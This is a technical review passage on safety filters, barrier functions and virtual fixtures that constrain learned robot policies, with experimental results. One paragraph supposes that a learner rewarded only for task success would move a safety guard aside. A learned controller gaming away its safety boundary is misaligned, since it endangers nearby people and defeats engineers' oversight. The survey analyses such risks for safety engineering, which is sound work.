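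*Diffusion-based Virtual Fixtures* (Bilaloglu, Löw and Calinon, 2024) starts from similar data, which may be noisy and incomplete. Its method takes a few marked regions on a surface, each with a setting such as a contact force, and spreads the settings smoothly over the rest by solving the heat diffusion equation. The spreading isn't learned, but the marks can come from an expert or a learned vision model. If a vision model labels a fragile area as sturdy, the method will spread the wrong force around it. The two simulated experiments used regions assumed to be marked by an expert, so they don't show how often this would happen.

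*A Unified Framework for Probabilistic Dynamic-, Trajectory- and Vision-based Virtual Fixtures* (Mühlbauer, Weber and colleagues, 2025) gives learning a much larger role. Some fixtures learn movements or paths from demonstrations, and others use camera images to find a target. Each fixture outputs a force and a measure of its uncertainty, and the system gives more weight to the more certain forces. Suppose one fixture outputs 10 newtons to the left and another outputs 10 newtons to the right with twice the standard deviation. The first gets four times the weight, so the combined force is 6 newtons to the left, even if the first fixture is wrong.

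The system can also run automatically, with the fixtures moving the robot while a person watches and can step in. In this mode the fixtures are a learned controller, so "non-learned boundary" is the wrong description. Engineers still set the stiffness limits, which do not come from the demonstrations.

In *MOMO*, Knauer, Fiorini and colleagues (2026) use fixtures of this kind to guide people while they record demonstrations for an industrial robot. They caution that the fixtures don't guarantee good demonstrations, and that bad demonstrations still affect the skills the robot learns. The same system has a better example of a boundary that isn't learned. A language model interprets spoken requests such as "go slower near the box", but it can only choose from functions that a developer has checked, with values inside fixed ranges. It may still pick the wrong function.

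A fixture's path and varying stiffness can also be learned from a few demonstrated points. In *Learning Geometry-Aware Virtual Fixtures From Sparse Demonstrations* (Mühlbauer, Piacentino and colleagues, 2026), a user moves a surgical research robot to a few points along an intended cut, and a program fits a smooth path through them and estimates its uncertainty at each step. The fixture guides the tool firmly near the recorded points and more gently elsewhere. The operator can leave its area of influence to do something else, so it is an aid rather than a boundary. The team tested it with ten people cutting artificial tissue.

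A learned boundary can still come with a guarantee. If a program fits a path to three points and then freezes it, an engineer can plot the path, compare it with the drawing and make it a hard limit. The engineer can do this without trusting the program, just as a machinist can measure a jig without trusting the toolmaker. A wall that the robot recomputes from every new image is harder to approve because it doesn't exist until the robot is running. In Pye's terms, only the frozen path is predetermined when production begins.

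A factory that needs a virtual wall recomputed from the camera's estimate of each panel's position can put a fixed wall around it. A separate controller with certified axis and space limits enforces the fixed wall, stopping the arm if it goes far outside the area where panels normally lie. A camera error could still misplace a hole, but it couldn't send the drill far beyond that area.

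## Safety filters that correct a learned policy's actions

A separate controller can stop an arm at a fixed virtual wall, but this usually ends the task too. A safety filter is a program that checks each action a policy proposes and changes any that would break a stated constraint, so the policy can keep working close to a boundary. Many of the filters researchers have attached to vision-language-action models use a control barrier function, which turns a boundary in space into a limit on each movement.

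### How a control barrier function works

The method starts with a function h of the robot's state x. Engineers choose h so that it is zero or more wherever the robot is safe, which makes the safe set

h(x) ≥ 0.

The next step is to limit how fast h can fall. With a positive constant α, called the gain, the condition is

dh/dt ≥ −α h(x).

The condition allows h to fall quickly far from the boundary, where h is large, but does not allow it to fall at the boundary, where h is zero. If every action meets this condition, the safe set is forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts in the set stays in it.

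Finally, the filter looks for the allowed action u that is closest to the one the policy requested:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α h(x).

Suppose a tool moves in a straight line towards a wall at x = 0.10 m. The distance left is h = 0.10 − x, and it falls at the tool's speed, v. With a gain of 5 per second, the condition becomes

v ≤ 5 × (0.10 − x).

At 0.08 m the tool may approach at no more than 5 × 0.02 = 0.10 m/s. If the policy outputs 0.25 m/s, the filter reduces it to 0.10 m/s, the nearest allowed speed. A command of 0.06 m/s goes through unchanged, and so does any command to back away. If the policy keeps commanding too much speed, the tool slows down as it approaches the wall. It has 7.4 mm left after a fifth of a second and about 0.13 mm after a full second, and it never reaches the wall.

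In two or three dimensions, the filter limits only motion towards the wall. If the policy requests 0.25 m/s towards the wall and 0.15 m/s along it, the filter reduces the first speed to 0.10 m/s and leaves the second unchanged, so the tool slides along the wall.

Like the program behind a virtual wall, a real filter updates only at intervals. At 20 updates a second, the tool in the example can cover at most a quarter of the remaining distance between updates. At fewer than five updates a second, it could go through the wall.

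### Brakes and sensors

The example also assumes that the arm can change speed instantly. A tool approaching at the maximum allowed speed has to slow down at a rate equal to the gain times its speed. At 0.5 m/s this is 2.5 m/s², which is easy for the arm in the virtual-wall example. But that arm needs 25 mm to stop from that speed, so if someone puts a box 20 mm in front of the moving tool, the tool will hit it. The distance to the box is still positive, so the state counts as safe under the formula, but the motors can't brake hard enough to meet the condition. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) makes the same point about mobile robots and concludes that a barrier based on distance alone is generally not enough. The function h also has to account for speed and braking.

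The filter uses the measured position of the tool, which may differ from the true one. If the reading is 5 mm too low, a tool at 0.08 m appears to be at 0.075 m, and the filter allows 0.125 m/s instead of 0.10 m/s. The reading reaches 0.10 m only when the tool is at 0.105 m, so the tool can go up to 5 mm into the wall. The filter's log would show no violation, because the computed h never goes below zero.

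A margin like the one for virtual walls can absorb this error if engineers know how large it can get. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) adds such a margin to the condition on h, and estimates a learned vision model's worst error from how densely its training data cover the situation. A newer version, *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026), also assumes a known bound on the error. Engineers can find this bound for a joint sensor by measuring its error. Finding one is much harder for a vision model that sometimes misses an object completely, because a margin of some millimetres can't compensate for a wall the model didn't detect.

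### Keeping the policy on its own path

A safe correction can still ruin the task. Most policies learn from demonstrations recorded without a filter, so when the filter pushes the arm sideways, the resulting distribution shift may make the policy's next actions erratic. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) addresses this by training on more varied demonstrations.

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, leave the policy as it is and change the filter. Their path-consistent filter keeps the arm on the path the policy chose and changes only its speed. It first computes a smooth trajectory through the policy's latest chunk of movements. Then, up to 1,000 times a second, it checks the next short stretch of that trajectory followed by a full stop along the same path. It compares every place the arm could be during that time with every place a nearby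 person or object could be. If the two regions don't overlap, the arm executes the stretch. Otherwise, it carries out the stop that passed the previous check. An arm that starts in a safe state therefore always has a verified stop available.

In tasks that involve touching a person, the filter permits contact below an energy limit. The limit is 0.265 joules for a hand that is free to move away, 0.014 joules for a hand the robot could clamp, and 0.001 joules for the eye. For an arm with an effective mass of 2 kg, these limits correspond to speeds of about 0.51, 0.12 and 0.03 m/s.

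An arm under this filter resembles a drill in a bushing because its path is fixed and only its timing can vary. But the policy chooses the arm's path, whereas a toolmaker chooses where a bushing goes. The filter can stop the arm from hitting a hand on the way to the panel, but it can't correct a hole that the policy puts in the wrong place.

Slowing the arm could cause a policy to make mistakes if its training included no slow movement. The researchers therefore gave the policy only camera images and joint angles, not speeds, so a paused arm produces much the same input as one moving through the same position.

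They tested the filter in simulation on three tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut over a peg. A ball moved around on the table during the work. Over 100 rollouts, the mean success rates were:

| Method | Mean success | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy without a filter | 0.91 | No |
| Path-consistent system with braking switched off | 0.70 | No |
| Control barrier function | 0.04 | Yes |
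| Path-consistent braking | 0.69 to 0.72 | Yes |

Braking barely reduced performance, as the second and fourth rows show, so it does not explain the drop from 0.91 to 0.70. All the methods except the first converted the policy's hand movements into joint movements, and Römer and colleagues think small errors in this conversion most likely caused the drop, which was largest on the nut. The barrier filter also had to work with this conversion, so its score of 0.04 should be compared with 0.70, and the drop is still very large.

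Planning through a whole chunk of movements also helped, since success fell to between 0.41 and 0.44 when the filter handled them one at a time.

In the physical tests, a Franka arm did three tasks: sorting blocks while a person reached into the same area, taking blocks from a moving hand, and bringing a forkful of food to a mouth. In the measured feeding runs, the mouth was a hole in a printed face. With 30 attempts in each setting, average success was 79% without the filter and 80% with it. Every unfiltered attempt broke a safety constraint, and none of the filtered ones did. In the sorting task, the arm succeeded in 43% of attempts with a barrier filter and 80% with the path-consistent filter.

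A violation means that the regions the arm and the person could reach overlapped while the arm was moving too fast. This is a much stricter test than checking for collisions, and the unfiltered robot did not hit someone in every attempt.

The guarantee depends on assumed limits on the errors in measuring people and objects, on how far the arm strays from its commands, and on the speed and acceleration of everything that moves. If a hand can move at 2 m/s and the arm needs 0.15 seconds to stop, the filter has to allow for the hand being anywhere within 30 cm of its last measured position, plus the measurement error. A lower assumed speed lets the robot work closer to people, but the guarantee then doesn't cover anyone who moves faster. The guarantee also doesn't cover anyone the sensors miss.

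Braking also can't steer an arm around a stationary obstacle. If the policy's path runs through a box, the arm stops in front of it and stays there. Römer and colleagues designed the filter for moving objects and leave stationary ones to future work.

A barrier filter can have similar trouble, because the nearest safe action may hold the arm against an obstacle without leading around it. In *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*, Park, Hong and colleagues (2026) add a program that compares a route to the left with one to the right when the policy's planned path runs into an obstacle. The filter then prefers safe actions that follow the better route. In simulation, this raised the share of episodes without a collision from 64.69% to 69.06%, and the share that also completed the task from 47.19% to 49.69%. The second gain is about eight episodes out of 320, so it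 could easily be chance.

### Constraint manifolds

An engineer can also change what the policy's actions do so that every action is safe, instead of looking for the nearest safe one. Tölle and colleagues used this approach, called ATACOM, in the air hockey experiment and the pick-and-place tests with π0. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), an article by the method's developers, explains it with a sphere. A point on a sphere stays on it if it always moves in a direction tangent to the surface. Similarly, all the arm positions that keep an air hockey mallet at table height form a surface, called a constraint manifold, in the space of joint angles. If the policy can only choose directions tangent to this surface, the mallet stays at table height.

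Most safety constraints set a limit rather than an exact value, so the method adds a slack variable, s, for the unused room. For the wall at 0.10 m, this gives

x + s = 0.10, with s ≥ 0.

The tool can approach the wall only by using up slack, and the method makes this harder as the slack runs out. The tool therefore slows down near the wall, much as it does with a barrier function.

The action that reaches the robot has three parts:

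a_safe = a_drift + a_error + B a_policy.

The matrix B maps the policy's action into the tangent directions. The drift term compensates for changes the robot's own dynamics would cause, and the error term moves the robot back toward the safe set if it has left.

The error term is necessary because computers act in steps. On a sphere with a radius of 1 m, a straight step of 10 mm along the tangent ends 0.05 mm above the surface. After a metre of such steps without correction, the point is 5 mm off the surface. Halving the step length would halve the total error. According to Robohub, engineers can make violations as small as they like by shortening the steps, but can't remove them entirely.

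The safety layer ran at 60 updates per second in the pick-and-place tests, four times as often as π0 chose actions. All the runs with the layer were safe, and the average success rate stayed about the same. The success rate rose in the easiest task because the arm no longer hit the table and knocked its own grip out of line. Successful runs took an average of 25 seconds with the layer and 23 without it. The largest delay came when picking up a ball next to a cardboard box, where the average rose from 23 to 30 seconds.

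To get these results, the layer needs the robot's state, a model of how the robot's actions change that state, and a smooth formula for every constraint. A vision model outlined the obstacles in the camera images, but the team drew the boxes around them by hand to make sure the boxes were reliable. The tests are therefore good evidence for the layer itself, but they don't show much about how well it would work with automatic vision.

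An action that satisfies every constraint now may also leave no way to satisfy them later. Robohub gives the example of a prey animal that avoids each predator at every step until the group has trapped it. Two people approaching a robot arm from opposite sides could trap it in the same way.

### Learned vision and the missing wall

A table stays where it is, so an engineer can measure its position once. A milk carton on the table could be anywhere, and most filters for vision-language-action models use other learned models to find it. These filters apply fixed mathematics to the learned models' estimates of the carton's position.

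*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such filter. Given an image of the scene, a vision-language model names the one object most likely to get in the way, and a second learned model locates it in the image. Depth cameras supply 3-D points on the object's surface, and a fixed procedure fits an ellipsoid around them. The filter then uses a barrier function to keep this ellipsoid apart from another one around the gripper. The filter's own calculation takes about 0.36 milliseconds, roughly a fiftieth of the time the policy needs.

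Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will never hit the obstacle as long as the system identifies the obstacle correctly and both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent. In 1,600 simulated episodes with π0.5, the filter reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 82.9% to 31.1%.

The researchers attribute most of these collisions to vision errors. The system chose the wrong object, misjudged its position or underestimated its size. For instance, the procedure removes noise by discarding the 20% of points farthest from the object's centre, so the ellipsoid may leave out the handle of a jug. Other collisions involved parts of the arm behind the gripper, which the filter doesn't cover.

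The filter also raised task success from 57.8% to 67.5%, whereas a barrier filter performed badly in the tests by Römer and colleagues. In Hu and colleagues' scenes, an unfiltered arm often knocked over an obstacle that then hid the object it needed, so avoiding collisions helped with the task. The obstacles also stood still, while the ball in Römer and colleagues' tests kept moving through the work area. However, Hu and colleagues' filter could push the arm up to heights that were rare in the training data, where the policy sometimes behaved erratically and never returned to the task.

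### Whole arms and moving hazards

Three filters from 2026 extend this work. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding. The system divides the workspace into small cells, marks the ones that contain something, and then solves Poisson's equation, which also describes the shape of a stretched membrane under pressure. The solution is zero on the surfaces of all obstacles and rises smoothly in the free space between them, so it can serve as h. The filter applies the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm and the held object, with a margin to cover the gaps between points.

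Smaller cells make the map more precise but slower to update. A uniform map with 1 cm cells took 262 milliseconds to update, during which a hand moving at 1 m/s travels 26 cm. With 3 cm cells over the whole workspace and 1 cm cells only around the task, an update took 8.5 milliseconds, during which the same hand travels less than 1 cm.

In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids. Learned models identify the hazard once, at the start, and a simple non-learned method then tracks it from image to image.

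Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, protect only the gripper but update the position of every object at each step. All three teams tested their filters with π0.5 on versions of the same simulated tasks:

| Filter | Obstacles | Collisions, without → with filter | Tasks completed, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Still | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
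| Wilkinson and colleagues | Still | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% |
| Agarwal | Mostly moving | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |
| Park, Zhang and colleagues | Moving | 76.3% → 26.9% | 69.4% → 69.1% |

The teams used different obstacle movements and definitions of a collision, so the rows aren't directly comparable. Two of them also tested the filter by Hu and colleagues under their own conditions. In the tests by Wilkinson and colleagues, the robot collided in 27.0% of episodes with that filter, about three times as often as with the whole-arm filter, but it completed 68.1% of tasks rather than 55.5%. The share of tasks completed *without* a collision was similar, at 54.4% with Hu and colleagues' filter and 52.1% with the whole-arm filter. The stricter whole-arm filter mainly replaced collisions with unfinished tasks. Whether that is better depends on what the robot might hit, such as a milk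 carton or a person.

Much of the benefit came from protecting the held object. When the whole-arm filter did not account for it, collisions rose from 8.8% to 23.3%. A robot carrying a long part can hit something with the part even if every link of the arm is clear, and a filter designed around the empty gripper would not prevent this.

These figures come from simulations with noise-free depth measurements. On a physical arm, the system used two laser scanners and two stereo cameras. The arm twice put a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way. This shows that the filter can run fast enough on real hardware, but not how often it would fail.

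The physical system also has a weak point that the simulation doesn't measure. The arm has to touch the banana, so a learned detector draws a box around the banana and the system removes everything in that box from its map of obstacles. If someone's fingers are inside the box, the system may remove them too.

Agarwal measured how much protection the filter lost because of imperfect vision and tracking. In one set of tests, the hazard moved 300 mm away during the episode, and the unfiltered policy collided 46.0% of the time. A filter that used only the hazard's starting position reduced this to 30.3%. Tracking the hazard reduced it to 22.4%, and using the hazard's exact shape and motion, which only a simulator can supply, reduced it to 18.4%. Better vision would therefore have lowered the remaining 22% collision rate by only about four percentage points.

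The rest must have other causes. The filter doesn't cover the upper arm, predicts the movement of the other links only approximately and doesn't account for the hazard's speed. The benchmark is also strict, since it counts any disturbance of the hazard by more than a millimetre. Counting only recorded contacts between robot and hazard lowers the average over all six types of hazard motion from 27.3% to 13.2%.

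In six of 624 episodes, the vision-language model named the wrong object, so the filter guarded that object instead of the real hazard. The averages don't show these rarer errors.

When no action satisfies the constraints, the current version of this filter executes the policy's original action and logs the event, so the boundary disappears when the robot is in the most trouble. The filter by Park, Zhang and colleagues makes an emergency stop instead. Stopping is safer in most cases, though it won't help if the hazard is moving towards the arm.

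A small physical robot arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with Agarwal's filter and in 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without it.

### Who decides what counts as an obstacle

A robot that picks up a cup has to touch the cup, so its filter has to identify the target object. Park, Zhang and colleagues use the policy to do this. A policy like π0.5 contains many attention heads, small components that determine which parts of the input affect each step of the computation. They found one whose attention usually falls on the object the arm is about to approach. Their filter exempts that object and treats everything else as an obstacle. If no object clearly stands out, it exempts nothing.

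The new filter takes less than a millisecond and handles moving obstacles better than a filter that starts with perfect information but never updates it. With moving obstacles, the new filter had collisions in 26.9% of episodes, compared with 70.8% for the other filter. With stationary obstacles, the new filter did somewhat worse, at 27.4% compared with 20.8%.

But the boundary is no longer independent of the policy. If the policy mistakes a hand for the cup, the filter may exempt the hand. Retraining could also change what that attention head responds to, so engineers would have to test the filter again. In the researchers' data, the attention head was less focused on the correct object from early on in episodes that ended in failure, which suggests that the filter and the policy tend to fail together.

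Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) train the filter itself in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*. A user types a constraint such as "avoid the milk box", and a learned model, called a critic, estimates whether the proposed action will eventually violate that constraint. If the critic predicts a violation, the filter substitutes an action that the critic rates as safe. One filter can therefore handle many constraints, including some that no engineer has written as a formula.

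This kind of filter does not guarantee safety. In a task where the robot moved a block past other objects, collisions fell from 76% to 46%, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. Vision was only part of the problem, because a version that received the exact positions of all the objects completed 60% of the tasks but had the same collision rate. In a table-wiping task, the filter that relied on images reduced collisions only from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt wiped up dropped from 62% to about 6%.

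The filter did respond to the user's instructions. In a separate test, the arm aimed at one of two objects, and the user had told it to avoid one of them. It touched the forbidden object 26% of the time and the other 74%. With objects that weren't in the filter's training data, it touched the forbidden one 52% of the time.

*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) also trains a filter, for robots that move among obstacles. It starts with a barrier filter that has access to exact positions, then trains a second filter to imitate the first from ordinary camera images. The first filter's guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to the second, for the same reason that a policy trained on safe demonstrations isn't necessarily safe.

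Training a filter on constraints in everyday language also requires a way to recognise violations. Tabbara and colleagues showed eleven vision-language models 250 images in which the robot had disturbed a forbidden object and 250 in which it hadn't. The most accurate model overall, Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, correctly called 95.2% of the harmless images safe but caught only 56.4% of the violations. Several others caught almost none, because they called nearly every image safe. The researchers therefore defined failure by distances measured in the simulator when they trained their filter. A constraint such as "don't put anything heavy on something fragile" can't be measured so simply.

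## How learned policies perform inside a boundary

Most of the filters in the last section were added after the policy had finished training. A robot can also learn a task with the boundary in place from the start, which may make the task easier but leave the policy unable to do it without the boundary. *Learning to Scaffold the Development of Robotic Manipulation Skills* (Shao, Migimatsu and Bohg, 2019) reports both effects in an early experiment with a physical fixture.

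### A fixture that the robot places for itself

The system learned to put a peg in a hole, turn a bolt with a wrench, and fit a thin block into a shallow slot, as a battery fits into a phone. Each task had a fixture to help. The peg task's fixture kept the peg from slipping past the hole.

Training ran in simulation, in two loops. In the outer loop, a program used a depth image of the scene to choose a position for the fixture. In the inner loop, a policy learned the task by trial and error with the fixture in that position. The policy's reward was the position's score, so the program learned to choose positions where the fixture helped most. In the physical tests, one arm placed and held the fixture while another did the task.

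With the fixture in its best position, the simulated peg policy succeeded nearly 80% of the time. A policy trained without a fixture reached 20%, and took 40,000 steps to get there instead of 5,000. On the physical arms, policies with fixtures completed all five peg insertions, all five bolt turns and four of five slot insertions. Policies trained without fixtures failed all fifteen attempts. Five attempts per task are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, since a policy that succeeds 55% of the time has a one-in-twenty chance of five successes in a row. The overall difference between 14 out of 15 and none is still clear.

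Shao and colleagues then gradually removed the fixture, moving it 1 cm further from the hole every 2,000 steps while the peg policy continued to train. Success dropped to 30% and then to about 10%, half the rate of the policy that had never had a fixture. In another version, a virtual force field stayed where the fixture had been and pushed the peg back. Success again dropped to 30%, but recovered to 70% by the time the fixture was gone. On the physical arm, this version inserted the peg in all five attempts, while the version without the force field succeeded in one of five.

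The policy had come to rely on its boundary. With something solid beside the hole, it had little need to learn to stop the peg in the right place by itself. The recovery shows that a policy can adapt to a softer boundary in the same place, but not that the policy no longer needed one, because the force field is itself a virtual fixture.

In this experiment the learning system also chose where to put the fixture, and its outer loop scored each position only by how well the task went. A fixture that covered part of the hole blocked the peg and earned no reward, so the program learned to avoid such positions. The same scoring would be dangerous if the fixture were a guard that kept the arm away from a person's hand. If the guard slowed the work, the program would learn to move it aside. The general argument for fixtures assumes that the controller cannot move them.

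### A filter across the policy's usual path

*Intervention-Robust VLA*, from November 2026, measured the effect of adding a boundary to policies trained without one. Its method, InteR-VLA, changes the demonstrations and leaves the filter as it is. In the experiments, a physical Franka arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a small drawer. An obstacle blocked the direct route to the goal in every run.

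The team trained each policy on 200 demonstrations. In the ordinary set, the same kinds of obstacle were present but out of the way, so the demonstrator went straight to the goal. The team also collected two sets with more varied routes. In one, demonstrators took curved or offset routes with nothing in the way. In the other, they went over or around an obstacle that blocked the direct route. Each varied set replaced 150 of the 200 ordinary demonstrations.

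The filter was a barrier filter of the kind that Hu and colleagues designed. The team tested π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1, with 20 runs in each setting. The table shows how often they completed the task:

| Task and policy | Ordinary data, no filter | Ordinary data, filter | Varied routes, filter | Obstacle avoidance, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
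| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Every run in the first column of results included a collision, and no run in the other columns did. For π0.5 on the sponge task, the filter eliminated collisions but cut successes from six runs in 20 to one. All six successes without the filter involved hitting the obstacle, so a factory that counts only collision-free successes would have gained one success in 20 runs by using it. The gain was small because the filter pushed the arm into positions that the demonstrations hadn't covered, and the policy rarely recovered.

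More varied demonstrations solved much of this problem. Variety seems to have mattered more than quantity, since π0.5 still completed 50 to 60% of the sponge runs when the team cut the 150 varied demonstrations to 50. Some of the benefit carried over between tasks. When the team trained π0.5 on 100 ordinary drawer demonstrations and 100 sponge demonstrations that involved avoiding obstacles, it closed the drawer in 65% of runs, compared with 5% with ordinary data alone.

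The 240 filtered runs in the table had no collisions, which would put the collision rate below about 1.3% if all the runs were comparable. Hu and colleagues' simulated tests went much worse. The most likely explanation is that the vision system had to find only one obstacle in the scenes in the table.

Filters don't always reduce task success as much as they did for π0.5 here. Römer and colleagues found their unfiltered policies in an unsafe state 56% of the time, yet path-consistent braking had little effect on success. In the π0.5 test, however, that kind of braking would have stopped the robot in front of the stationary obstacles.

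*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a filter that uses an exact simulator to predict what an action will do. The filter raised the share of safe runs by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark. In three of the tests with π0.5, the success rate changed by less than three points. A physical robot has no exact simulator of its surroundings, so these figures show what a filter could achieve with much better predictions.

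### Training safety into the policy

A policy that learns from varied demonstrations to go around obstacles may no longer need the filter. A growing number of researchers take this view and try to train safety into the policy itself. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with vision-language-action models for a simulated household robot.

They began by looking for situations that provoke unsafe behaviour, using a collection of 150,000 simulated indoor scenes. The hazards included narrow corners, obstacles that had gone out of view, fragile objects close together, objects balanced on an edge, and dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. Each unsafe step or event added 1 to the cost of a run. The training then solved a constrained problem:

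maximise R(θ) subject to C(θ) ≤ b,

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, R is its expected reward, C is its expected cost and b is a budget. In practice, the training program subtracts λC from the reward. The multiplier λ works like a price on violations, rising while the policy is over budget and falling when it is under.

Zhang and colleagues compared the result with FLaRe, a method that also uses reinforcement learning but rewards only task success:

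| Task | Average cost per run, FLaRe → SafeVLA | Success, FLaRe → SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 12.4 → 1.9 | 82.2% → 86.5% |
| Pick up an object | 7.1 → 0.4 | 91.2% → 92.8% |
| Find and pick up an object | 43.4 → 8.1 | 60.5% → 63.7% |

Over the three tasks, the cost fell by 83.58% and the success rate rose by 3.85%, or about three percentage points. In scenes that made success almost impossible, SafeVLA's average cost was 2.20, while FLaRe's was 71.68, largely because the robot kept colliding with things. Training of this kind can also cover hazards that are hard to express as a distance, such as nudging one object so that it knocks a knife off a table.

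These improvements are large, but they don't amount to a boundary. Zhang and colleagues set the budget at 20% of FLaRe's cost, which allows about 2.3 violations per run in the object-finding task. A policy that averages 1.9 satisfies the constraint but still breaks safety rules in a typical run. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) points out that an average can also hide rare disasters. A policy that behaves perfectly in 99 runs and commits 200 violations in the hundredth averages only 2 per run. SafeVLA greatly reduced its worst runs in testing, but the constraint didn't require that.

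The protection also depended on the training scenes. When Zhang and colleagues trained on simple one-room scenes without the special hazards, the cost of finding an object rose from 1.9 to 5.0. Changing the colours in the test scenes raised the cost of picking up an object from 0.4 to 1.8, and the cost of the combined task to 15.3. Both were still well below FLaRe's costs under normal conditions. The only evidence from physical robots is a demonstration of one pick-up task.

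Hu and colleagues object that this approach treats safety as a soft goal and has no explicit mechanism to enforce a limit while the robot runs. The unfiltered tests of InteR-VLA support that concern. In the sponge task with the filter off, π0.5 avoided collisions in 80% of runs after training on varied routes and in 65% after training on obstacle avoidance. With unfamiliar obstacles, those rates fell to 50% and 35%. The same policies had no collisions with the filter on.

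The comparison isn't entirely fair to SafeVLA. The InteR-VLA policies only copied demonstrations, with no penalty for collisions in training. Their results show that good demonstrations are not enough, but not how well a penalty would have worked. SafeVLA's remaining violations are better evidence that penalties are not enough either.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) tries to close some of those gaps. A learned model estimates which situations are still safe, and the policy is trained to seek reward inside that region and to recover near its edge. This reduced penalties for violations by 57% on average and raised the success rate by 0.13 over SafeVLA. But the safety scores used in training come from a vision-language model, and such models missed many violations in the tests by Tabbara and colleagues.

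### Taking the filter away after training

A fairer test would train one policy with a penalty and run it both with and without a filter. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, did this with a much simpler robot, a simulated disc that has to cross a room without hitting obstacles or walls. They trained it in four ways and tested each policy in 1,000 random rooms:

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
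|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor safety reward | – | 51.4% |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with only a filter performed excellently while the filter stayed on, but without it did worse than a policy that had never had any protection. The same thing happened to the peg policy when Shao and colleagues removed its fixture. The filter-trained policy likely did worse because the filter had prevented the collisions that the ordinary reward would have penalized, so the policy never learned to avoid driving at obstacles.

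The safety reward gives the policy that information without collisions. It subtracts points whenever the filter would have to change an action, and subtracts more for larger changes. The policy can therefore learn to propose safe actions itself. Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot this way. It climbed stairs 30 cm high and avoided obstacles without a filter, even when commanded to move straight at them.

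The filter still reduced failures after the better training. In 1,000 rooms, the policy with both forms of training failed about 10 times with the filter and 73 times without it.

Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, explain in more detail why a filter can spoil training. In the earlier example of a tool approaching a wall, the filter reduced a command of 0.25 m/s to 0.10 m/s, and it would reduce a command of 2 m/s to the same speed. Both commands then earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't teach the policy to prefer the slower one. Some training methods even overvalue the faster command, because they credit it with a result that the filter produced. The filter also keeps the robot out of near-collisions, so the training data contain few examples of how to escape from one.

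The effect was extreme when three simulated robots had to cross an arena with four obstacles. With a common training method and a filter, the robots learned to reach their goals every time. When the researchers removed the filter, the robots still reached their goals, but 98.3% of the episodes included a collision.

The researchers wanted to remove the filter because a joint filter needs data on what every robot is doing, and with 20 robots its calculation took 16.9 milliseconds, about a third of the time available for each step. They had the policy learn only from actions the robots had actually carried out, and imitate the filter in invented situations where a collision was close. Without a filter, the resulting policies had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes when each robot sensed only its surroundings. Most of this safety came from imitating the filter, since a policy trained on that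 alone also avoided every collision in the hardest setting.

The result held less well in other conditions. When the robots could observe the whole scene, the policies collided in 7 to 8% of episodes. A policy trained with three robots collided in 7.0% of episodes when it controlled sixteen. The safety reward from *CBF-RL* also did much worse in these tests than in the original ones. It worked well for one robot, but with three robots that had momentum, 23 to 67% of unfiltered episodes included a collision.

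### A guarantee without the filter

Gadipudi and colleagues also give their policy a kind of guarantee. A barrier filter requires dh/dt ≥ −αh, where h is the remaining distance and α is the gain. Suppose an unfiltered policy breaks this condition by at most ν, so that

dh/dt ≥ −αh − ν.

When h has fallen to −ν/α, the right-hand side is zero and h cannot fall any further, so the small errors don't add up over time. With a gain of 5 per second and an excess speed of at most 0.02 m/s, the robot can go at most 0.02 / 5 = 0.004 m, or 4 mm, past its safety line. If the line is 10 mm in front of the obstacle, the robot won't hit it.

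Finding ν is difficult because engineers can measure how closely the policy imitates the filter only in the situations they sample, while the bound needs a limit that holds in every situation the robot meets. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore assume that the training situations cover the real ones well enough, and even then they can only limit the probability of a collision. The proof also works best for robots that can change speed instantly. For robots with momentum, the researchers relied on tests, including 18 flights with small quadrotors. In 17 of those flights, every drone reached its goal without contact.

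Engineers would have to measure ν again after every update, because this proof, unlike the one for a bushing, covers only one set of parameters.

### Pressing against the boundary

Reliance on a filter matters less if the filter stays in place. Oh and colleagues prove that keeping it need not reduce performance in the long run. Their perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. A policy behind this filter can therefore produce every safe behaviour and no unsafe one, so its best possible performance equals that of the best safe policy.

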